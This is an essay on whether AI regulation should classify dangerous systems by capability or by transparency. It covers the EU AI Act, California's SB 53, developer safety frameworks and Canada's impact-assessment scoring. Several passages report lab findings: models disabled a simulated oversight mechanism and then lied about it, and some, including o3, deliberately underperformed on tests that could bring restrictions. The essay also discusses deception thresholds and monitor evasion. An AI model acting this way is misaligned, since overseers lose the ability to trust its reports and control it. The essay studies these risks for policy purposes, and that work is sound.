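# Capability or transparency: how regulation should decide which AI systems are dangerous

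## What the two kinds of test look at

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) tend to put strict duties on a few systems and leave most alone, so they need a test to decide which systems get the strict duties. Most tests in force are based on what a system can do, or on something easier to measure that tends to rise with ability, such as the amount of computation used to train it. A rival kind of test would be based on how well people understand the system. A system that nobody can explain, predict or check would face the strict duties even if its abilities were modest. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about which observable property best indicates danger.

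### Triggers and duties

The test that selects which systems a rule covers is the rule's *trigger*, and anything the developers or users of those systems must then do is a *duty*. A legislature can pair any trigger with any duty, so Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, can propose a new trigger for laws on the most advanced ("frontier") AI and leave open whether the duties should be mild or severe.

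In AI regulation, transparency is mostly a duty placed on developers rather than a test of which systems are covered. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. Its stated intent is "to create more transparency", according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But the law applies on the basis of scale. As Brookings summarises it, developers of the largest foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) must produce safety frameworks, incident reports, internal governance systems and whistleblower protections. How well anyone can explain a model does not affect whether the law applies.

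The European Union's AI Act has the same structure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that one article classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk if their training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and a separate article sets the stricter requirements. Other rules in the Act apply to systems based on their purpose. Grady, in *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability*, quotes a clause of the proposed text requiring that users be able to interpret the output of "high-risk" systems. This transparency requirement applies to systems because of the area they work in.

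A *transparency criterion* imposes duties on the basis of how well a system is understood. Those duties might be, for example, a licence requirement or a ban on certain uses, and they need not involve publishing anything.

### Capability, propensity and risk

A *capability* is what a system can do when well prompted, equipped and tuned for the task. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that current systems' abilities come partly from the software around the model and the computing power available while it runs, so the same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to work. A poor test result may therefore mean that the system is weak or that the tester put too little effort into *elicitation*, the evaluators' term for bringing out a system's full ability.

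A *propensity* is what a system tends to do when it is able to choose among actions. A model may be perfectly able to write a convincing lie and hardly ever write one. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, argue that abilities alone do not suffice to explain or predict behaviour. European regulators seem to agree. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, providers must examine propensities as well as capabilities, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The law firm BCLP gives the Code's examples: skill at cyberattack and at evading human oversight count as capabilities, while lawlessness and misalignment with human intent count as propensities. (This examination is a duty too. It plays no part in selecting the models.)

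The two properties also differ mathematically. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model in psychological testing, which gives the chance that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ succeeds at a task of difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, and $a$ sets how steeply it climbs. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. With a propensity, too much can hurt as well as too little, so they multiply two such curves, one for a lower limit $b_l$ and one for an upper limit $b_u$:

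$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

The factor $A$ rescales the peak to 1. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve goes to 1, leaving the capability model as a special case. The paper's example is a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50% chance of \$30 and a 1% chance of \$500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at \$15. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and a timid one takes the certain \$10, so both choose wrongly, even if both can calculate the expected values.

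For regulators, a threshold of "more than a stated level" therefore suits capabilities better than it suits many propensities. But the band in the formula marks success at a task, not safety, so a legal ceiling could still make sense for a trait such as deceptiveness.

*Risk* combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Some industries regulate it directly. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation standard that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider comparable estimates for AI highly unreliable so far, and advise companies to use risk limits mainly as a guide in setting capability thresholds. Capability and transparency are both substitutes for risk, and there would be little reason to argue about them if risk were easy to measure.

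### Misuse, loss of control and the three factors

*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a criminal has a model write software for breaking into a hospital's network. *Loss of control* is harm from a system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they fail to stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a separate research agenda for each.

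The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves "loss of control" for extreme cases, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The wider meaning suits a discussion of triggers better, because a regulator would also want to catch the smaller failures that come before. The report also describes laboratory tests in which models, instructed to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. Some cases can involve both misuse and loss of control, such as when a person deliberately directs a system to escape human control.

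Either kind of harm requires three things to happen, so its probability splits into three factors:

> chance of harm = chance that the system is able × chance that it, or its user, tries, given ability × chance that the attempt is not stopped

As an example with invented numbers, if there is a 50% chance that the system is able to cause harm, a 10% chance of an attempt if it is, and a 20% chance that nobody stops the attempt, the chance of harm is the product of the three, or 1%. Halving any factor halves the result. The formula covers only likelihood, so severity has to be considered separately.

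In misuse, the middle factor depends mainly on how many people want to do the damage and think of using this system for it. A model that refuses a criminal's request has stopped the attempt, so refusals belong to the last factor. In loss of control, the middle factor is the system's own propensity to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues name three similar conditions for loss of control, namely sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. The environment matches the factors least closely, because a system's access to tools and its permissions affect both what it can do and how easily people can stop it, while the importance of the systems it touches mostly affects severity.

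A capability test measures only the first of the three factors. It can still be decisive, because if a system cannot do the damage, the product is zero whatever anyone intends. If the system can do the damage, a cautious regulator may assume the worst case for the other two factors and treat the first as an upper limit on the product.

A transparency test bears mainly on the second and third factors, because people who understand a system can better foresee what it will attempt and notice in time. Opacity does not make an attempt likely, and an opaque system may have entirely harmless tendencies, but nobody can confirm that it does. A transparency criterion therefore addresses possible hazards that testers could not have found, while a capability threshold addresses those they have found.

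The factors also influence each other. Bengio and colleagues list deception and the evasion of oversight among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, so greater ability can raise the chance that an attempt goes unstopped. They also report experiments in which models scored below their usual level when given information that high scores would lead to restrictions. Measuring ability may therefore also require some insight into the system.

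### Compute and area of use as stand-ins

Training compute and area of use are stand-ins for capability. They belong on the capability side of this dispute because a regulator can apply them without knowing whether anyone understands the system.

A compute test uses the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy for capability. *Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends compute as the most suitable metric at present for identifying models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and risk, is available early, and outsiders can verify it. Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter. The correlation with capability does not always hold. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models of its day at coding and mathematics but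 almost certainly fell below the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in a 2024 Californian bill. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants frontier laws to replace "yesterday's compute threshold" with a definition based on capability.

Area of use is a looser proxy. A *use-based tier*, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, covers areas where a mistake would hurt someone, so it is more closely related to severity than to any of the three factors. Koessler and colleagues note that the AI Act's risk categories are not based on the likelihood and severity of harm, although other writers have called the boundaries between them risk thresholds.

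### Four senses of transparency

"Transparency" covers at least four properties of a system and its surroundings, and a system can have one without the others.

*Interpretability* is how far people can understand how a model's internal workings cause its behaviour. Grady's example is a decision tree for whether an employee should work from home, based on whether it is Friday and whether it is raining. Anyone can trace how these two facts lead to the result. A random forest combines the results of many such trees, perhaps thousands. It usually performs better, but inspecting any single tree no longer explains the forest's overall result.

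*Auditability* is how far outsiders have the access and records they need to check a system and its developer's claims. Suppose a company hires testers but gives them only two days and no access to the model's internals, and they find no weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that this does not show the risk is low, since teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws. Auditability depends as much on contracts and record-keeping as on the technology. Accordingly, the guidance on AI agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus lists auditability under design and development, and "legibility" under operation and monitoring.

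*Monitorability* is how far a model's written reasoning and actions let an observer detect misbehaviour. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model received questions about dangerous knowledge and a notice that high scores might lead developers to remove the ability. Its written steps, which Bengio and colleagues reproduce, include the possibility that the task is a test and the option of deliberately performing poorly. An observer could read this without understanding the model's internals. Monitorability is fragile because training that penalises unwanted behaviour can produce outputs that the monitor fails to detect.

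*Predictability* is how accurately people can forecast a system's behaviour in new cases before running it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards or away from traits such as risk aversion. They estimated how strongly each model showed a trait from one set of questions, then predicted its behaviour on tasks they had held back. Forecasts that combined propensities with capabilities were more accurate than forecasts from either alone, and the researchers did not need to look inside the models. The result is limited because they had induced the tendencies themselves, and such tendencies are presumably easier to forecast than ones nobody induced. In the later account by Romero and colleagues, the gain from combining the two on existing benchmarks involved one trait, the habit of answering without the necessary knowledge, on question sets where half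 the questions had no answer in the text supplied.

Disclosure is different from all of these. Bengio and colleagues use "institutional transparency" for how much organisations publish about things such as their training data or safety measures. A developer could publish everything it knows about a model and still be unable to explain the model's behaviour, and a bank could fully understand its lending formula but keep it secret.

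### Four systems that separate the tests

Four systems show where the two triggers give different results. The first is a loan scorecard that adds points for income and past repayments and compares the total with a cut-off. The second is a spam filter built on a neural network, where nobody can reconstruct why it blocked a particular message. The third is a hypothetical program that can break into well-defended networks and is made entirely of rules that an engineer can read and follow. The fourth is a current frontier model, which has wide abilities and internals that its own developers only partly understand.

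| System | Able to do large-scale harm? | Can people follow its workings? | Caught by a capability threshold? | Caught by an interpretability criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan scorecard | No | Yes | No | No |
| Spam filter | No | No | No | Yes |
| Readable break-in program | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frontier model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" for the frontier model's ability is cautious. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. The answers in the last column depend on what transparency means. A spam filter with a steady, well-measured error rate might pass if it means predictability, and a frontier model that reasons in plain words might pass if it means monitorability. A use-based tier would sort the four systems differently, and would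 probably include the scorecard because it is used to decide who gets credit.

All four combinations of ability and opacity are possible, but some are more common than others. Grady notes that many of the best-performing machine-learning models are hard to interpret fully. No real program is both as readable and as powerful as the break-in program in the example. For now, the two triggers would select mostly the same frontier models. In practice, they would differ mainly on the many systems that are opaque but weak.

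## Rules that classify by compute, use and capability

The European Union's AI Act classifies finished AI systems by their use, so a program that screens job applicants faces strict duties and one that recommends films does not, even if the same company built both on the same model. General-purpose models have no fixed use, so the Act classifies them by capability and treats training compute as evidence of it. California and New York use compute itself as the test, together with the developer's revenue. The leading developers have also written capability thresholds for their own models, and these come closest to a direct test of whether a model could help cause a catastrophe.

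### Use as the trigger

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page on the law, describes four levels of risk for AI systems: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The law bans practices at the unacceptable level, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. Most of its requirements for lawful systems apply at the high-risk level, and Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

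Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by the laws in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment of whether it meets the rules. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. A system can also be high-risk if it is used in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and access to services such as credit. A CV-sorting program is high-risk because recruitment is on the list.

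Systems in a listed area are exempt if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming documents by type. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and this is the only step in the Annex III route where anyone assesses the risk of the particular system. Providers must write down their assessment before they sell the system, and national authorities can ask to see it.

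The strict duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Its preamble cites delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance.

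The Omnibus also narrowed the product route. A component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The preamble excludes components that serve only user assistance, convenience or efficiency, and it leaves the provider to determine the intended purpose. The test is easy to apply and predictable because a provider knows what its product is for before building it, but classification depends partly on the provider's own description of the product.

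The newest ban in the Act, which applies from 2 December 2026, prohibits AI systems that generate sexual abuse material involving children or intimate images of real people without their consent. It covers systems intended for this, as well as systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose providers lack reasonable safeguards against it. The European Parliament and Council state that providers may still develop the underlying technical ability to generate images. Of the three factors, the ban on the second group depends on the system's ability and the lack of safeguards, regardless of its purpose. This suggests that lawmakers found a purpose test too easy to avoid for a tool that can do many things.

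Opacity was one reason for these rules. The European Commission says they are needed because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, and so cannot easily tell whether it treated someone unfairly. The preamble to the Omnibus also lists unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency among the risks that the high-risk duties address. But opacity is not a criterion in Article 6, so a film recommender that nobody can explain stays outside the high-risk tier. Duties about explanation, such as those in Article 13, apply only after a system has been classified by its area of use.

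### Compute as evidence of capability

A test based on purpose is hard to apply to a model that can write essays, plan experiments and search software for flaws. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk AI system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine that could go into many civilian or military machines. The engine may be dangerous before anyone knows where it will be used. The Act therefore puts these models in a separate class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and Article 51 sets the rules for which models belong to it.

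A model enters the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The Commission can also add a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if it decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Providers of models in the class must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

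Training compute comes in one paragraph later. The law *presumes* that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a language model at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the line. With 120 billion parameters and the same data it would take about $1.08 \times 10^{25}$ and cross it. The developer can do this sum before training starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it.

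The legal test is capability. Compute is only evidence of it, because exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that the provider may try to rebut. A model below the threshold can still belong to the class if evaluators find that its capabilities are high enough, or if the Commission so decides. This matters for small models such as o1-mini, whose abilities were greater than its compute would suggest. EU law can in principle cover such a model, while a law based on compute alone could not.

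When the Commission decides on its own initiative, it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, none of which concerns how well anyone understands the model. Three of them concern what went into the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used. Others concern what the model can do, including the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The rest concern reach, measured by the number of registered users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach affects how many people might try to misuse a model and how widely a failure would spread, though it has little to do with ability.

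The definition of high-impact capabilities is also less closely tied to danger than the name suggests. Article 3 defines them as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, without referring to any level of harm. As the most advanced models improve, an older model could drop out of the definition even though it would be just as useful to a criminal as before. The compute figure limits this effect, since a model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations stays under the presumption unless its provider rebuts it or the Commission raises the figure.

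The Commission can change the figure, and must do so when needed to keep up with the state of the art. It appears not to have done so. Article 51 still set the figure at $10^{25}$ in the spring of 2026, and none of the 47 recitals in the preamble to the July 2026 Omnibus mentions Article 51 or the compute figure.

There is also no good evidence that the Commission has put a model into the class on the basis of its capabilities. One website has made an unconfirmed claim that it did so in May 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* cites a Commission statement, made shortly before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, that the 60-member scientific panel had held its first meeting. The newspaper's account mentions no designation. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes formal information requests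 that the Commission's AI Office sent in late August. Some of these concerned safety, security and outside evaluation, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself. So although the legal test is capability, the compute presumption probably determines nearly all classifications for now.

### A benchmark score for "high-impact capabilities"

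To classify models by capability, the Commission would need a way to measure it. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre, gathered 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 and published six of their studies, which do not bind the Commission. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) set out a method for combining several benchmark results into one number.

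The method starts with a table of models' scores on a set of benchmarks. The worked example covers more than 30 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of the MATH collection, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Models that do well on one of these tend to do well on the others. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models, and Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this combination as general capability.

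For a new model with score $x_i$ on benchmark $i$, the calculation is

$$\text{Score} = \sum_i c_i\,\frac{x_i - m_i}{s_i}$$

where $m_i$ is the average score of the models in the table, $s_i$ measures how widely their scores spread, and $c_i$ is the weight that the technique gives to the benchmark. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread puts easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. With the numbers from the example filled in, and each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula becomes

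$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA} + 2.30\,\text{MATH} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

The regulator then picks a reference model it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

A hypothetical model that gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on the MATH problems and 88% on HumanEval would score $1.82 + 1.47 + 1.15 + 1.74 - 5.25$, or about 0.93, just below the threshold. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, and four more correct answers would lift the model over the threshold. Any numerical threshold has borderline cases, but they matter more here because the method has models answer with some randomness, so the same model can score slightly differently on each run. The study recommends averaging three runs on three of the four benchmarks, which reduces the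 problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The proposal tests models in stages to avoid running every benchmark on weak ones. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The others are tested on GPQA-diamond and the MATH problems, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that remain are tested on the other benchmarks, which would ideally include expensive ones in which the model acts as an agent and repairs real software or builds machine-learning systems. As a rough guide, a benchmark is too expensive if it costs more than \$1,000 to run on a comparable model or takes a skilled person more than three days.

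Much of the proposal deals with developers that might deliberately score low. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but they have a reason to want lower ones if a high score brings legal duties. They could train a model to do badly on the chosen tests or test it half-heartedly. To prevent this, Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on reputation, since customers also read these scores and a low one loses sales. They would also specify exactly how to run each test, ban training on the test questions to raise or lower the score, and use the regulator's score if it is substantially higher than the developer's with the same methods. These measures are fairly convincing for question-and-answer tests but weaker for agent tests, where results depend on the tools around the model. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that developers could more easily hold back on agent tests.

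The proposal would also need regular updates. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models all score close to the maximum, and Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that HumanEval had reached that point by May 2025. They recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is now far behind the most advanced models, so a regulator applying the Act's definition today would have to choose a different reference model and probably different benchmarks.

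A deeper limitation is that the score measures general ability. Hobbhahn and colleagues deliberately favour benchmarks of this kind over tests for specific failures or propensities, and warn that coding benchmarks would not help to assess abilities in biology. A regulator who uses the score to find dangerous models has to assume that dangerous abilities accompany general ones. Evidence from cybersecurity gives this assumption some support. Mondaq reports that the skill of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model at finding and exploiting software flaws seems to stem from its broader abilities, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its weak points. It is less clear whether the same holds for biological weapons, where much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work.

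Still, a benchmark score would register an improvement that compute misses, since better training data or methods can make a model more capable without any extra compute. But nobody can calculate the score before the model exists.

### Pairing capability with safety benchmarks

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that even a good measure of capability would miss some dangerous models. A model could score below the frontier on general benchmarks and still readily help with a cyberattack. He therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that would classify models by both their general capabilities and their results on safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour. One such benchmark, AI Luminate from the industry group MLCommons, prompts models for dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour and counts how often they comply. Many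 models fail more than 10% of the time.

Testing would have two tiers. All general-purpose models would first be given a cheap capability test and a quick check for manipulation and signs of loss of control. Models that scored low and showed no warning signs would generally need no further testing. The remaining models, and any model meant for a sensitive area such as medical diagnosis, would go on to detailed tests for specific risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

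Vanschoren does not say whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. If a model had to be highly capable and also show harmful tendencies, the class would be smaller than the present one and would exclude very capable models that showed no such tendencies. If either were enough, the class would be larger and would include some weaker models. His argument that safety benchmarks catch models outside the frontier works only if either trigger is enough. But his tiers are closer to requiring both, because most weak models would never reach the detailed tests. They could therefore miss a model with modest general ability and unusual knowledge of one dangerous subject, even though such cases motivate the proposal.

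The safety benchmarks also mix different properties. Vanschoren describes them as a filter for propensities, but several measure ability. For loss of control, he cites the time horizon developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it can complete on its own half the time. This measures how much a model can do unsupervised, but not whether it would turn against its operators. Tests of whether a model refuses criminal requests relate to the last of the three factors. So the dual trigger covers more of a model's behaviour than a pure capability test does, but it doesn't measure how well people understand the causes of that behaviour.

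The proposal would also be hard to fit into the law. Article 51 refers to capabilities and, for Commission decisions, to impact, but not to propensities. The Commission can supplement the benchmarks and indicators, but it is doubtful that this power covers a test of what a model tends to do. Vanschoren himself describes the available tests as immature, especially for manipulation and loss of control.

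### Compute and revenue in California and New York

California's SB 53 gives compute a stronger role than the EU does. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one. Because compute is part of the definition, an evaluation cannot bring in a model below the threshold or exempt a weak model above it.

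The second half of the test is the company's revenue. A developer of a frontier model counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than \$500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework, while smaller ones have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information when they release a model. If a company with revenue of \$200 million and a company with revenue of \$2 billion trained identical models with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, only the second would have to publish a framework. The revenue threshold spares start-ups, universities and others that may be unable to afford compliance, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is.

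The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 combined a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations with a test based on the cost of the compute. The amended law, which is due to take effect in 2027, follows California in using $10^{26}$ operations and revenue above \$500 million.

These tests are appealing because a developer can check them with simple arithmetic and its accounts. But the duties still involve capability. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state therefore uses compute to choose which companies the duties apply to, and lets those companies decide which capabilities are dangerous.

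### Developers' own capability thresholds

Several developers had written such thresholds before any law required them. The EU compares a model with other models, whereas the companies describe a dangerous ability and test whether the model has it, so their thresholds don't change when competitors' models improve.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how such a threshold leads to a safeguard. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks abilities in three areas that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two levels. A model at the *High* level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the *Critical* level could create unprecedented ones.

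In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working code to exploit them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a broad goal. The worry is that one person with such a model could break into military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

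OpenAI runs automated tests to decide whether a model has reached a level, and investigates more thoroughly where needed. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. These can include training it to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting some functions to vetted customers and protecting the model from theft. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, because it could do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. The 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

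The definition of Critical refers only to what the model can do, so a model can qualify whether or not OpenAI can explain how it finds the flaws. Understanding how the model works matters at the next stage, when OpenAI has to judge whether its safeguards will hold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is similar. Its 2025 version set one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a higher one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Models that reached the lower threshold needed stronger protection against misuse and theft. In May 2025 Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. Anthropic has since rewritten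 the policy, which now has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and, for novel weapons, the higher CB-2.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In 2025 it described one for models that might deceive their overseers. At the lower level, a model has enough awareness of its situation and enough stealth that, without further precautions, the company could not rule out that it would seriously undermine human control. Monitoring the model's written reasoning might then be enough of a precaution. At the higher level, the company could not rule this out even with such monitoring. The threshold concerns an ability, but evaluators can only apply it by asking how much an observer would notice. So a capability threshold for loss of control can depend on how well the model can be monitored.

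These policies are flawed as regulation because the companies choose the thresholds, run most of the tests, and can rewrite the rules when they become inconvenient. Vanschoren also notes that the policies share no common standards. But these are problems with who decides, and a legislature could adopt the same definitions and give the testing to someone else.

### Why capability is an attractive trigger

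The best argument for a capability trigger starts from the three factors whose product is the chance of harm. None of them can exceed 1, so

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{able})$$

If good evidence puts the chance that a model can help to build a biological weapon at no more than 1%, then the chance that it actually helps to build one is also at most 1%, even if every user is malicious and every safeguard fails. This limit still holds if someone steals the model or if people who download it remove its safeguards, either of which would undermine other assurances.

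The same inequality is true of the other two factors, so the mathematics alone doesn't favour capability. Showing that an attempt had a 1% chance of happening would give an equally good limit. But evidence about capability is easier to get. Understanding a model, however well, doesn't reveal what the people who obtain it want. To establish that the model's own tendencies are harmless, evaluators would have to show that they stay harmless in situations nobody has yet tried. To show that a model lacks an ability, evaluators can give it good tools, expert help and plenty of attempts, and see whether it still fails. The resulting limit is only as good as their effort and no longer holds once someone builds better tools around the model, but it doesn't require them to foresee anyone's intentions.

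A capability threshold can also cover both misuse and loss of control, since the two draw on many of the same abilities. A model that can break into well-defended networks could do so for a criminal, or on its own to evade human supervision. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance which is more likely. Measures of propensity and understanding mainly address loss of control, because a perfectly obedient and well-understood model could still be very useful to a criminal.

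Severe harm requires a capable system only when the system has to find its own way to cause it, not when people have already put it in charge of something dangerous. A crude program that controls a dam or a chemical plant could cause a disaster through a simple fault. This is a reason to keep use-based tiers for areas like critical infrastructure alongside the capability trigger, as the EU does.

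Another advantage of capability tests is that they don't require a theory of how the model works. To measure METR's time horizon, for example, evaluators need tasks, records of how long skilled people take to complete them, and a way to tell whether the model succeeded. They could apply the same test to a model with a completely different design. A test of how well people understand a model would require some agreement on what counts as an explanation, and it might need revision whenever designs changed. A capability test can also give a definite positive answer. If a model breaks into a test network, evaluators know it can break into that network, whatever explains its success, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't.

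A trigger based on capability also leaves weak systems alone, including opaque ones such as the spam filter. Under the step-by-step testing that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, even a weak general-purpose model would need only one cheap benchmark. Vanschoren warns that too broad a classification could impose disproportionate burdens, particularly on smaller companies. Such a classification would also spread a limited number of inspectors over thousands of systems that could not cause a catastrophe. Weak and opaque systems can still treat individuals unfairly, for example by refusing them credit, but a system's area of use predicts that kind of harm much better than its capability or opacity does.

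Finally, a capability finding helps show what to do next. If a model can find unknown flaws in critical software, its developer can restrict who uses that function, warn the software's owners and guard the model against theft. According to Mondaq, Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos, offering it only to vetted partners, partly to give defenders time to adapt. A finding that nobody understands a model gives much less guidance, since it doesn't identify which harm to prepare for.

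## Laws that already ask whether a system can be explained

Some legal rules already depend on how well people can understand a system. In Canada, a government department's algorithm gets a higher risk score if it is hard to explain. In the United States, software that advises doctors can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can check the basis of the advice. A French court and an EU court have each barred public authorities from certain uses of algorithms that rewrite their own rules. All four rules concern decisions about one person at a time, such as whether to grant a benefit claim or how to treat a patient. They are therefore better evidence that a transparency criterion can work in law than that it would identify systems capable of mass harm.

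### Points for opacity in Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires Canadian federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before they start using an automated decision system. The assessment gives the system an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The level determines which requirements the department must then meet, including the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement in decisions.

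The assessment is a questionnaire. According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, its 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points: 55 for the data, 52 for the impact of the decision, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the algorithm questions, which ask the department, among other things, whether the algorithm will be a trade secret, whether it "will be difficult to interpret or to explain", and whether it will keep learning while in use.

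A further 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If $R$ is the number of risk points and $M$ the number of mitigation points, then

$$\text{Score} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M < 0.8 \times 77 \\ 0.85\,R & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a department needs at least 62 mitigation points to earn the 15% reduction. Dividing the score by 169 gives a percentage, and the levels change at 25%, 50% and 75%.

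Suppose a department plans a system that recommends whether to grant a disability benefit, and the system scores 78 points on the questions that aren't about its algorithm. The table compares a simple version with an opaque one that keeps learning. The points are invented but stay within the official limits.

| Version | Algorithm points | Risk points in total | Mitigation points | Final score | Level |
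|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple written rules | 3 | 81 | 50 | 81 (48%) | II |
| Opaque and still learning | 12 | 90 | 50 | 90 (53%) | III |
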